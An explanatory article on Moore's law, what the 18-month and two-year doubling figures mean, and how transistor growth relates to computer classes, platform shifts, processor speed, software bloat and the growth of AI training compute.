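# Moore's law, software platform shifts and the growth of computing power for AI

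## What Moore's law measures and how growth rates are compared

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading computer chip doubles about every two years. It describes a trend in manufacturing rather than a law of physics. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the wiring between them. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who co-founded the chip maker Intel.

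Moore's law has led people to ask whether growth in hardware decides when software moves to a new platform, and whether computing power has grown at a different rate since the 2010s, when AI developers began using large amounts of it. A platform is a kind of computer together with the interfaces and tools for which most new software is written. In a platform shift, developers start writing most new software for a different platform, as they did when they moved from the minicomputer to the personal computer and later to the phone. Executives now apply the same reasoning to AI, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has compared its growth with Moore's law. Such a comparison means little unless it specifies which quantity grew, over which years, and how fast.

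A platform includes software as well as a processor, as Intel learned from IBM. At an anniversary event that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, Moore recalled a talk that he and his colleague Dave House had with Don Estridge, who ran IBM's personal computer business. House assumed that users would recompile their programs, or translate them again, for each new chip. Estridge corrected him, explaining that customers buy a program off the shelf and expect it to work. Every new Intel processor therefore had to run the old software. Intel once told a team to ignore compatibility and design the best processor it could. The result, the 432, was in Moore's words "kind of a minicomputer put on a piece of silicon", and it failed as a product. One failure is limited evidence, but it shows that a chip can become more capable without any software moving to it.

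### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore published the original observation in a trade magazine while he directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor. His article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), is mostly about cost. Putting more components on a piece of silicon spread its price over more of them, but it also made the circuit more likely to contain a flaw that ruined it. The cost per component was therefore lowest at an intermediate number of components, which was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components on a chip by 1975.

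Ten yearly doublings multiply a quantity by 2^10, or 1,024, so this was a forecast of thousandfold growth. Tom Halfhill, writing in Microprocessor Report (2004), pointed out that the article's figures do not quite match, since 50 components doubled ten times make 51,200, well short of 65,000. Moore probably started from a higher number. He later recalled extrapolating from the next chip due out of the laboratory, which had about 60 components, and ten doublings of 64 make 65,536. Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, counts only five data points on the graph. Moore wanted to persuade customers that integrated circuits, which until then mainly the military could afford, would become the cheap way to build electronics.

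The popular version of the law leaves out cost and counts only transistors. Moore's "components" also included resistors and diodes, and his number was the one that made each component cheapest, not the largest number a factory could fit on a chip.

Ten years later, Moore, by then at Intel, examined why his forecast had been so accurate. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, as engineers had filled space that earlier chips used for wiring and isolation. This source of growth was nearly used up. The charge-coupled device, a new kind of memory chip, had almost no wasted space, and Moore thought better design could add at most another factor of four.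 He expected the other two trends to continue, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

His own figures imply a slightly faster rate. A factor of 640 in 16 years is 9.3 doublings, or one about every 21 months. When an audience member asked Moore in 2005 how the law had turned out, he said the first decade had brought nine doublings instead of ten, and the pace since then had been "closer to every 21 months".

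The business scholar Ethan Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, is more critical of Moore's record. Moore predicted the new slope correctly, but the slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years, because the charge-coupled memories failed commercially when background radiation caused errors in them. Mollick also notes that Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore left out products that did not come close to the limit of what factories could make. With those chips included, the line would look much less regular. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed.

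That is a good objection to treating the 1965 article and the modern rule as a single sixty-year prediction, but it weakens the case for the two-year rate less. The Computer History Museum, in *2015: Moore’s “Law” Prevails for 50 Years*, compares the Intel 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors, with an Nvidia chip of 2015, which had 8 billion. Between the two chips, the transistor count grew 41 percent a year, doubling every 24 months.

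Sources disagree on whether Moore's law still holds. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that it has held for more than half a century, while Fortune (2024) says it is, strictly speaking, no longer valid as transistors approach the scale of atoms. The answer depends partly on what counts as one chip. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors, whereas doubling every two years from the 4004 would give only about 220 billion. But that chip takes up most of a silicon wafer, a disc that manufacturers usually cut into many chips.

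### Where the 18 months came from

Many accounts of Moore's law give a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore said in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months". In 2004, Halfhill attributed the number to people taking the midpoint between Moore's figures of 12 and 24 months.

House gave a better explanation of the 18-month figure at the 2005 event, and Moore, who was on stage with him, agreed. He said that doubling transistors every two years didn't help much in selling microprocessors, so Intel's marketing emphasized that their performance was doubling about every 18 months. Customers then repeated that figure as if it described transistors. House's account deserves more weight than Halfhill's guess because House worked at Intel at the time and was describing his own work.

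Performance and transistor counts don't always rise together. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions a second in 1989 and 41 million in a version released in 1991 with the same number of transistors.

The difference between doubling every 18 months and every 24 months is small over a few years but large over decades. Halfhill projected each version of the law from 50 transistors in 1965 to 2004. Doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's Pentium processors that year had between 125 and 170 million transistors, which is closest to the 24-month figure but still several times higher.

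### Five quantities that go by the same name

Strictly speaking, Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip. People often apply the name to four other quantities, each with its own growth rate.

**Speed per chip** is the number of calculations a chip can do in a second. For AI, the usual unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about 2 billion FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The common abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either the amount of work or the speed, an ambiguity discussed in the forum thread *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*. One unambiguous unit of work is the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does by running at 10^15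 FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

The number format also matters, because a chip can usually do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. The research group Epoch AI finds that AI chips' speed on 16-bit numbers has risen 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Special number formats and circuits built for AI have added to that growth. Without them, speed per chip has grown a little more slowly than transistor counts do under Moore's law, whereas it grew faster in the period House described.

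**Speed per dollar**, or price-performance, is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. This estimate is an average over all AI chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each, and is based on only twelve quarters of data. Speed per dollar stayed almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips.

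**Training compute** is the total FLOP in the final training run of an AI model, the calculation in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit data. It excludes earlier experiments and all later use of the model. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed and the time in seconds gives a training compute of 10^4 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could double this without better chips by renting twice as many or running them for twice as long. Training compute can therefore grow much faster than Moore's law without contradicting it. For leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026.

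**Total capacity** is the combined speed of all the AI chips in the world. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip on 8-bit numbers. In January 2026 the total stood above 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. This total is a stock that includes everything sold to date, while sales are the capacity added each quarter, so the two can grow at different rates. If chip makers sold the same amount every quarter, sales growth would be zero while the stock kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

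### Converting one growth rate into another

Some sources give a doubling time and others a yearly factor. The two are interchangeable. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a year contains 12/*d* doublings, so

yearly factor = 2^(12/*d*)

The doubling time in months is *d* = 12 × log 2 / log(yearly growth factor). A factor of 5 a year gives 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or 5.2 months.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
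|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 times | about 100 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | about 10,000 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | about 1 million times |
| 5.2 months | about 5 times | about 9 million times |
| 3.4 months | about 11.5 times | about 42 billion times |

People tend to underestimate how much a shorter doubling time matters over ten years. A quantity that doubles every 24 months doubles five times in a decade, growing by a factor of 2^5, or 32. One that doubles every 6 months doubles twenty times, growing by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576. Cutting the doubling time to a quarter raises the growth factor to the fourth power (32^4 = 1,048,576) rather than multiplying it by four.

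Epoch AI also expresses growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year. Growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude per year is a yearly factor of 10^0.7, which is again 5. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. Growth at a constant yearly factor therefore appears as a straight line, and a bend means the rate has changed.

Percentages need more care because they give only the increase. Growth of 41 percent a year is a factor of 1.41, and a factor of 2.5 is growth of 150 percent. Published figures can also mix annual and continuous rates. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips and reported growth of 31 percent a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". A quantity that grows 31 percent each year takes nearly 31 months to double. The two numbers roughly agree if the 31 percent is a continuous rate, the exponent in a curve of the form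 e^(0.31*t*), which works out at 36 percent over a full year. Mollick also measured transistors per square millimetre, which grow more slowly than transistors per chip whenever chips get larger.

Converting a growth rate to a different time period doesn't make up for a short record of data. Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing capacity grew at a rate of about 6 times a year in 2023 and 2.5 times a year since. If the 2023 rate held for a decade, quarterly sales would multiply by 60 million, compared with about 10,000 at the later rate.

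## 1965 to 1984: cheaper circuits and new classes of computer

In 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. He did not expect people to act on it, and later told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." By the mid-1980s chip makers were planning around it, and a few computer designers had already started large projects that depended on circuits continuing to get cheaper.

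### From forecast to production schedule

A chip maker must fund a product years before selling it, so its managers have to guess how complex rival chips will be by then. Moore's curve let the whole industry work from the same guess. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, publicized the curve in 1977 articles in Science and Scientific American. He reused Moore's graph but dropped the qualification that it covered only complex circuits. Readers saw in it nearly twenty years of unbroken growth, and other writers copied it widely.

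Mollick argues that competition from Japan then led chipmakers to treat Moore's prediction as a deadline. The main product was the dynamic random-access memory chip, or DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on. A new generation of DRAM with four times the capacity came out every two to three years. Each chip became much cheaper to make as output rose, so the first companies to sell a new generation could cut their prices. A latecomer had to match those prices while its own costs were still high.

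Once American chipmakers had rivals abroad, a company that fell behind Moore's law lost money, and one that tried to move faster than it could lose money too. American companies tried to get ahead with the 64K memory chip, which held about 64,000 bits, by building it with techniques they would need for the following generation, and the techniques caused delays. Japanese companies upgraded their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies held three quarters of the world DRAM market. In Mollick's view, the same delays a few years earlier would only have postponed the whole generation, because nobody else could have supplied the chips.

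In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie discusses Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies expect the doubling and invest enough to keep up with it, which produces the growth they expected. He complained that economists and sociologists treated the trend as natural, studying its effects and leaving its causes to others. Mollick's history of the DRAM market describes one of those causes.

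Shared expectations can coordinate investment in products that factories are able to make, but they could not make a success of the charge-coupled memories on which Moore's 1975 forecast had partly relied.

### Bell's law

A chip with twice as many transistors can go into a faster computer at the same price or a smaller, cheaper one. Moore's law does not determine which gets built. Gordon Bell, who joined the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1960 as its first engineering hire, proposed a rule for how these choices turn out. His Microsoft Research page, *Gordon Bell*, dates the rule to 1972, when the first computers built around a microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, were just emerging.

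The full statement of Bell's law came much later, in *Bell’s Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008). The paper defines a computer class by its price range, programming environment, network and interface. The programming environment is the operating system people write software for and the languages they write it in. The interface is how people or other machines exchange information with the computer. In effect, a class is a platform within a price range. At first the highest price in the range is about ten times the lowest, and cheaper versions of the same kind of machine often widen the range by another factor of five to ten.

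According to Bell, new classes of computer come from two or three years of intense competition among entrepreneurs. From two to hundreds of companies enter the market, and at most a dozen survive once it matures.

Bell describes three paths that computers take as circuits improve:

- **Constant price.** Makers of an established class keep charging about the same and offer more performance.
- **Minimal computers.** Designers build the smallest useful machine they can, at a much lower price, and people find new uses for it.
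- **Supercomputers.** A few builders compete to make the most powerful machine of the day, at whatever price the customer will bear.

Bell (2007), in *Bell’s Law for the birth and death of computer classes*, a longer draft of the same work, uses a calculation to explain why computers hold their price when the chips inside them get cheaper. If the computer costs 1 unit and everything else involved in owning it costs 3, the total is 4. A new model with twice the performance at the same price doubles the performance per dollar of total cost. A new model with the same performance at three quarters of the price only cuts the total to 3.75, which raises performance per dollar by 7 percent.

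Bell's comparison is a little unfair because it sets a doubling of performance against a price cut of only a quarter, but his conclusion also holds in a fairer one. Halving the price would bring the total cost to 3.5 and raise performance per dollar by 14 percent, and even a free computer would raise it by only a third. The calculation assumes that the buyer has a use for twice the performance. People who do not, or who have no computer at all, are the natural customers for a cheaper class of computer.

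Bell's law is best known for its claim that a new class of computer forms about every decade. Bell reasons that component density grows a hundredfold in ten years, so the functions of an older computer fit into a small fraction of a new chip. That growth means doubling every 18 months, the rate the 2007 draft uses for transistors per chip after 1975. At Moore's rate of doubling every two years, density grows only 32-fold in ten years and takes more than 13 years to grow a hundredfold. If Bell is right about how much improvement a new class needs, the slower rate implies a longer wait between classes.

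### Four classes and their prices

Mainframes were large shared computers for business records or scientific calculation. The first ones, beginning with the UNIVAC 1 in 1951, cost $1 million or more. According to Bell, the typical price rose to about $4 million and stayed in that range even as circuits improved, which is consistent with the constant-price path.

Smaller computers appeared within a few years. Users of the Bendix G-15 and the Librascope LGP-30 signed up for time and had the machine to themselves. DEC's PDP-1 of 1961 cost $120,000, according to The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell*, an obituary from 2024. Bell counts the PDP-8 of 1965 as the first true minicomputer. DEC designed it to be as small as possible and to serve as a component in other systems, where it controlled industrial processes and laboratory instruments. Ninety-two companies formed to make minicomputers, but by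 2000 only IBM and HP still sold them.

The microcomputer grew out of the calculator. In 1971 Intel's 4004 went into a calculator for the Japanese company Busicom. Calculator makers usually commissioned a special chip for each product, but the 4004 was a general processor running a calculator program. A later Intel processor, the 8080, went into the Altair, a kit computer that MITS introduced in 1975. The Altair led Bill Gates and Paul Allen to start Microsoft. In 1977 Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack introduced computers for homes and classrooms, which eventually sold in the tens of millions. IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981.

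Workstations, which are powerful single-user computers for professionals, became a commercial class at about the same time. Dozens of companies built them around Motorola's 68000 processor and the Unix operating system. Bell distinguishes workstations from personal computers mainly by their buyers, which were organizations rather than individuals. Xerox built an early workstation, the Alto, in 1973 but did not put it on general sale. Lampson (1988), in *Personal Distributed Computing*, estimates that it would have cost $40,000 as a product in 1974.

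| Year | Machine | Class | Price at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | UNIVAC 1 | Mainframe | $1 million or more |
| Mid-1950s | Bendix G-15, LGP-30 | Small computer for one user at a time | $60,000 to $120,000 |
| 1961 | DEC PDP-1 | Forerunner of the minicomputer | $120,000 |
| 1965 | DEC PDP-8 | Minicomputer | $18,000 |
| 1974 | Xerox Alto | Workstation | About $40,000 (estimate) |
| 1984 | Apple Macintosh | Personal computer | $2,495 |

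These dates fit a ten-year rhythm only loosely. The intervals are 14 years from the UNIVAC to the PDP-8, 10 from the PDP-8 to the Altair, and 6 from the Altair to the IBM PC. They average ten years, but three intervals are too few to establish a rhythm, and they depend on which machines are chosen. Bell is also inconsistent about when the minicomputer first appeared. He dates the class to 1960 in one price chart, names the 1965 PDP-8 as the first in his text, and lists minicomputers under the 1970s on his web page.

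The classes also overlapped in price. Minicomputers, including DEC's later VAX computers, cost from $10,000 to $1 million, which reached well into the price range of smaller mainframes.

This history has a larger weakness as evidence that chips decide when platforms change. The UNIVAC ran on vacuum tubes, and the small computers of the 1950s also came before the integrated circuit. Bell calls Moore's law the main basis for the rise and fall of computer classes only for the period after the microprocessor appeared in 1971. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the microcomputer and the workstation, which developed within a few years of each other.

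### Why a million-dollar computer did not become a thousand-dollar one

Suppose a computer costs $1 million, and the cost of the same performance halves every two years. Twenty years contain ten halvings, so the price at the end is

$1,000,000 / 2^10 = $977

Actual prices fell more slowly. Fourteen years after the UNIVAC, the same rule gives about $7,800, but the PDP-8 cost $18,000. Starting from the PDP-8, the rule gives about $25 for 1984, but a Macintosh cost a hundred times that. These comparisons are rough because the three machines differed in performance. Some of the gap exists because buyers got better computers instead of lower prices. A Macintosh, for example, could draw pictures on its own screen, which was unnecessary for a PDP-8 controlling laboratory instruments.

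The rest of the gap comes from the parts of a computer that don't get cheaper at the same rate as its circuits. If *F* is the cost of parts and labour whose price stays the same, and *V* is the cost of the parts that follow the two-year rule, then after *t* years

cost = *F* + *V* / 2^(*t*/2)

Suppose *F* is 2 percent of the million dollars and covers things like the cabinet, the power supply and assembly. After 20 years the circuits cost $957, but the fixed part still costs $20,000, so the computer costs about $21,000. The fixed part's share of the price has risen from 2 percent to about 95 percent.

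In practice the share was much larger than 2 percent. In *Butler Lampson's 1973 Xerox PARC memo "Why Alto?"*, Chiappa (2023) goes through a DEC price sheet from August 1971. A PDP-11/20 minicomputer system cost $44,050, of which the processor and its first 8 KB of memory came to $11,450. Additional memory, disk and tape made up the other $32,600, about three quarters of the price.

Memory and storage also got cheaper, but at different rates, and Bell stresses that a new class of computer needs all of its technologies to improve at comparable rates. Screens had to become affordable before each user could have one. Metal and power supplies could become more expensive. In 1986 Bell and David Nelson, the founder of the workstation company Apollo, jokingly proposed that computers cost roughly $200 a pound. The rule was consistent with how computers were priced, since a large share of the cost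 was for physical material rather than transistors.

### The Alto, a computer built ten years early

Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) took the falling cost of circuits into account when planning their work. In 1970 Robert Taylor, who was assembling PARC's Computer Science Laboratory, proposed that its members should each have a small computer with a display instead of sharing a central machine. Two of the lab's engineers, Butler Lampson and Charles Thacker, thought it was too early. Thacker recalls in *Personal Distributed Computing*, the hardware companion to Lampson's paper of the same name, that by 1972 progress, particularly in semiconductors, had made the difficulties look manageable.

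Lampson (1972) argued for building 10 to 30 machines in *Why Alto*, a memo written that December. He put the cost at about $10,500 each, split roughly equally between the disk, the memory and everything else, so the laboratory could afford one for every member. He presented the machine as a test of the idea that cheap, powerful personal computers would be useful, and wrote that if the laboratory's theories were wrong, it could find out why.

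The first two Altos were running in April 1973. McCreight, Lampson and colleagues (1979) say the Alto was built to find out how a small, low-cost machine could replace facilities that only much larger, shared systems then provided. It had a mouse, a connection to a new local network called Ethernet, and an upright screen of 606 by 808 dots, enough to show a full page. Each dot used one bit of memory, so a full-screen picture took 61,000 of the machine's 128,000 bytes. Using nearly half of an expensive memory for the screen made sense only to people who expected memory to become cheap.

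Sources differ on what the Alto cost Xerox. Thacker's paper gives about $18,000 for the original design and about $12,000 for a redesign in 1975. The Computer History Museum's *Alto I CPU with monitor, mouse, keyboard and 5-key chording keyset* gives $12,000 for the first Alto and attributes the figure to Thacker. The paper is the better source because it gives both figures and explains what changed. By its figures, the original cost about 70 percent more than Lampson's estimate. Xerox built 60 of the originals and then about 1,500 of the redesigned machines, mostly for its own engineers and scientists.

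None of this was close to a consumer price, and PARC's researchers did not intend it to be. They believed in starting work on a new kind of system five to ten years before it could become a commercial product. Lampson writes that they were confident the price would become affordable "before we could figure out what to do with it". Thacker counts the Macintosh, which did reach consumers, among the systems that the Alto inspired.

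| | Alto | Macintosh |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1973 | 1984 |
| Memory | 128 KB | 128 KB |
| Storage | 2.5 MB disk cartridge | One floppy disk drive |
| Screen | Full page, monochrome | 9-inch, monochrome |
| Price | About $40,000 if sold in 1974 | $2,495 |

From 1974 to 1984 the price fell by a factor of 16, or four halvings at one every 30 months. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the decade, so after inflation the fall was a little more than thirtyfold, very close to the 32-fold fall that the two-year rule gives. The match is weak evidence for the rule, because the $40,000 is a designer's later estimate for a product that never existed, and the Macintosh had a smaller screen and less storage. Lampson himself compares the Alto with an unnamed personal computer that cost about $3,500 in 1984 and had four times the Alto's memory and disk storage but half the display. On those figures the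 price fell by a factor of 11 before adjusting for inflation.

The bet on price was sound, but some of PARC's other forecasts were poor. In a 1972 editorial that Thacker quotes, Lampson predicted that within five years a computer as powerful as the IBM 360/65, a large mainframe, could cost perhaps $500 to make. Five years later Xerox was still spending about $12,000 on each Alto, although that included the disk and screen. Thacker admits that the Alto's designers, by contrast, underestimated how fast semiconductor technology would improve and how long people would use the machine. They gave it no convenient way to reach a larger memory. When Xerox later expanded the memory to 512,000 bytes, programs had difficulty using it, and software development suffered for years.

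Nobody at PARC thought of the spreadsheet, a program that recalculates a table of figures whenever the user changes one of them. Lampson attributes this to the laboratory having hardly any use for one beyond its annual budget and purchase orders. In 1979 VisiCalc, a spreadsheet for the Apple II, gave offices a reason to buy personal computers, even though the Apple II was much less capable than PARC's machines.

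### New users came first

Cheaper circuits alone don't explain when software moves. Mainframe owners had the most money to save by leaving, yet they were among the last to do so. By Bell's own dates, machines built from microprocessors did not displace mainframes until about 1995, thirty years after the PDP-8.

In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein study thirty years of the industry and conclude that the important competition was between platforms rather than companies. A platform's users own programs and data that work on it, and they know how to use it, so a newcomer that goes after them directly has to offer enough to outweigh what they would give up. Successful newcomers started with people whom the established platforms did not serve. Minicomputers went into laboratories and factories, and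 microcomputers went to hobbyists and households. The new platforms acquired software and improved in those markets before competing for the older platforms' customers, a pattern Bresnahan and Greenstein call indirect entry.

Bell puts the value of a user's data at 10 to 100 times the cost of the hardware. At the low end of that range, an organization with a $1 million mainframe has $10 million worth of data. A free replacement would save it at most $1 million, so if converting the data costs more than a tenth of what the data is worth, the organization is better off buying another mainframe. At the high end, the limit is a hundredth. This is why Bell expects IBM's System/360 design, introduced in 1964, to go on running old software "forever".

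Compatibility also slowed change within a new class. The Intel processor in the first IBM PCs could address 1 MB of memory. Motorola's 68000, which workstation makers were already using, had a design that Bell says could address 4 GB. Hundreds of companies copied the IBM design, and the industry then waited for Intel to catch up. Bell thinks IBM's choice of Intel held back the personal computer by a decade. That may overstate the delay, but most personal computer software did not move to the more suitable chip, even though it was on sale.

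Falling hardware costs also did not guarantee success for the companies that already dominated the industry. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) use the histories of IBM and Microsoft to examine why leading firms often fail to lead in the next technological era, even though the threat of losing their position gives them a strong incentive to innovate.

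Bell has a good reply, because his law covers more than transistors. He attributes new classes of computer to a combination of hardware, programming environments, networks, interfaces, applications and sales channels, which entrepreneurs bring together. He expects users to change classes only when a cheaper one meets their needs and also does something new. He names VisiCalc as the program that established the personal computer at work. On this reading, Bresnahan and Greenstein explain in detail how a class wins its customers, and their explanation is compatible with Bell's law.

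But the reply makes the law harder to test. The Next Platform praises it as a law that cannot "run out of gas", because it concerns whole systems and not transistors. A rule with that many ingredients can fit almost any history, and it gives little help in predicting when the next class will arrive. Asking which ingredient was missing in each case is more useful. Taylor's personal computers had to wait for better semiconductors in 1970, and in 1974 the Alto was still too expensive to sell. By 1977 shops sold affordable computers, but offices lacked a program worth buying one for.

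## 1985 to 2012: faster processors, larger programs, and the end of rising clock speeds

Every new Intel processor ran the old software, so buying a new computer made existing programs faster. From the mid-1980s until about 2003 the gain was large, and software companies came to rely on it. After that, transistor counts kept rising, but the speed of a single processor grew much more slowly. Software had benefited mostly from the increases in speed, which had seemed to be part of the same trend as the increases in transistor counts.

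### Growth in the speed of a single processor

*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026), the opening chapter of a widely used textbook, charts the speed of the fastest microprocessors since 1978. The measure is SPECint, a set of test programs that do mostly whole-number work, such as compiling code and compressing files.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
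|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1986 | 25 percent | 3 years |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52 percent | 20 months |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23 percent | 3.3 years |
| 2011 to 2015 | just under 12 percent | about 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 9 percent | 8 years |

At 52 percent a year, processor speed grows about 1,200-fold in seventeen years. Doubling every two years, as transistor counts did, multiplies a quantity by about 360 over the same time. Growth of 52 percent a year doubles speed every 20 months, close to the 18 months that House gave for the performance of Intel's processors.

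Growth did slow, but 9 percent a year is a better figure for the late 2010s than the roughly 3 percent given in many accounts. The lower figure comes from the sixth edition of the same chapter, published in 2017, in which Hennessy and Patterson estimated that speed was doubling only every 20 years. Because of its date, that edition's latest rate covered very few years. The total gain since 1978 is 50,000-fold in that edition and 90,000-fold in the new one.

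Another problem with scores since 2007 is that the fastest ones come from machines that automatically split a program across several processors, which hides how fast each processor is. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) removes this effect and finds growth of about 21 percent a year after 2004, close to the textbook's 23 percent. Estimates at the time varied widely, and Bill Dally of Nvidia had put the rate nearer 5 percent.

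People also make errors when they convert between rates. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) cites Hennessy and Patterson for a doubling every two years from 2003 to 2010. That would be 41 percent a year, nearly twice the rate in their chart.

### Why more transistors did not always mean more speed

Three Intel processors from the textbook's tables show the two trends diverging. The clock rate is the number of steps a processor takes each second, measured in millions (MHz) or billions (GHz).

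| | Intel 486 | Pentium 4 | Core i7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1989 | 2001 | 2010 |
| Transistors | 1.2 million | 42 million | 1,170 million |
| Clock rate | 25 MHz | 1,500 MHz | 3,333 MHz |
| Processors on the chip | 1 | 1 | 4 |

From 1989 to 2001, the transistor count grew 35-fold and the clock rate 60-fold. From 2001 to 2010, the transistor count grew 28-fold, doubling about every 22 months as Moore's law would suggest, but the clock rate only slightly more than doubled.

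If a manufacturer halves the width of everything on a chip, four times as many transistors fit in the same area, but each one switches only about twice as fast. Even while clock speeds were rising, designers had to find ways to turn the extra transistors into speed. They put small, fast memories called caches on the chip, so the processor waited less for data. They also made processors work on several instructions at once, a technique called instruction-level parallelism.

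Hennessy and colleagues estimate that better semiconductors alone would have raised processor speed by 35 percent a year from 1986 to 2003. By 2003, better design had made processors 7.5 times as fast as they would have been with better semiconductors alone.

Instruction-level parallelism eventually ran into a limit that more transistors could not remove. If a processor starts four instructions at each step and takes 15 steps to finish each one, it has up to 60 instructions in progress. If a quarter of them are branches, where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet, the processor has to guess the outcomes of about 15 branches. To have a 90 percent chance of guessing all 15 correctly, it must be right 99.3 percent of the time on each one (0.993^15 ≈ 0.90). Few ordinary programs are that predictable, and every wrong guess wastes work and electricity.

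### Windows, icons and Wirth's law

Graphical interfaces became common only once memory and processors were cheap enough for ordinary buyers. PARC's researchers already had windows and a mouse on the Alto in the 1970s. Microsoft introduced Windows in 1985, and it became the usual interface of IBM-compatible computers during the 1990s.

Drawing a picture takes much more work than displaying text. A text screen with 25 lines of 80 characters takes 4,000 bytes of memory, at two bytes per character. A screen of 640 by 480 dots in 16 colours takes 153,600 bytes, nearly 40 times as much. When a user moved a window or scrolled a page, the computer might have to change most of those bytes.

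Niklaus Wirth, a Swiss computer scientist who designed programming languages, argued in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that much of this work was unnecessary. He recalled that a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes around 1970. By 1995, editors for programmers took 100 times as much, though they still just inserted, deleted and moved text. He offered, "with a touch of humor", a law he credited to a colleague named Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." People now usually call it Wirth's law.

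Wirth blamed software companies for adding almost any feature customers asked for, and customers for not distinguishing essential features from pleasant ones. He also blamed deadlines, since the first product on the market usually beat a better one that came later. To show there was another way, he and Jürg Gutknecht had built a system called Oberon between 1986 and 1989. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took less than 200,000 bytes.

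Taken literally, the law is probably false, and Wirth gives no timings to support it. His figures for editors measure size, which grew a hundredfold in 25 years, doubling about every 45 months. According to the textbook, the capacity of memory chips used to quadruple every three years. At that rate, it would have grown about 100,000-fold over the same 25 years, so an editor took up a much smaller share of a memory chip in 1995 than in 1970. Oberon is also an imperfect comparison because its basic interface had only text, without the pictures and icons that many buyers wanted.

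Wirth's weaker claim, that programmers used up much of the gain, is more convincing, though some of that use was sensible. Hennessy and colleagues point out that faster processors let programmers use languages such as Java and Python, in which programs run more slowly but take less time to write. Companies could pay programmers to add features instead of paying them to save memory, as they once had.

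Faster processors did not help when nobody knew how to write the program. Slater (1998) wrote in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report that personal computers probably had enough processing power for a really useful writing assistant, but that no one seemed able to create the software. Checking grammar properly required an understanding of meaning that programmers did not know how to code. Slater was right that the lack of a method was a separate obstacle, but he was probably too optimistic about the hardware, since the language models that eventually did this job need far more computing power than a 1998 computer had.

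### How much came from better algorithms

A program can also get faster when someone finds an algorithm, or procedure, that solves the same problem in fewer steps. In 2010 a panel of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Their evidence came from one kind of problem, solving systems of linear equations.

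Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, checked whether this was typical. Using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they identified 113 families of algorithms, where each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. For each family, they then worked out how the worst-case number of steps had fallen since the first algorithm.

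The gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem. A simple way to sort a list of *n* items takes roughly *n*² steps, and a better one takes roughly *n* log₂ *n*. For 1,000 items, the simple method takes about 1 million steps and the better one about 10,000, so the better method takes about 100 times fewer steps. For 1 million items the ratio is about 50,000, and for 1 billion it is more than 30 million.

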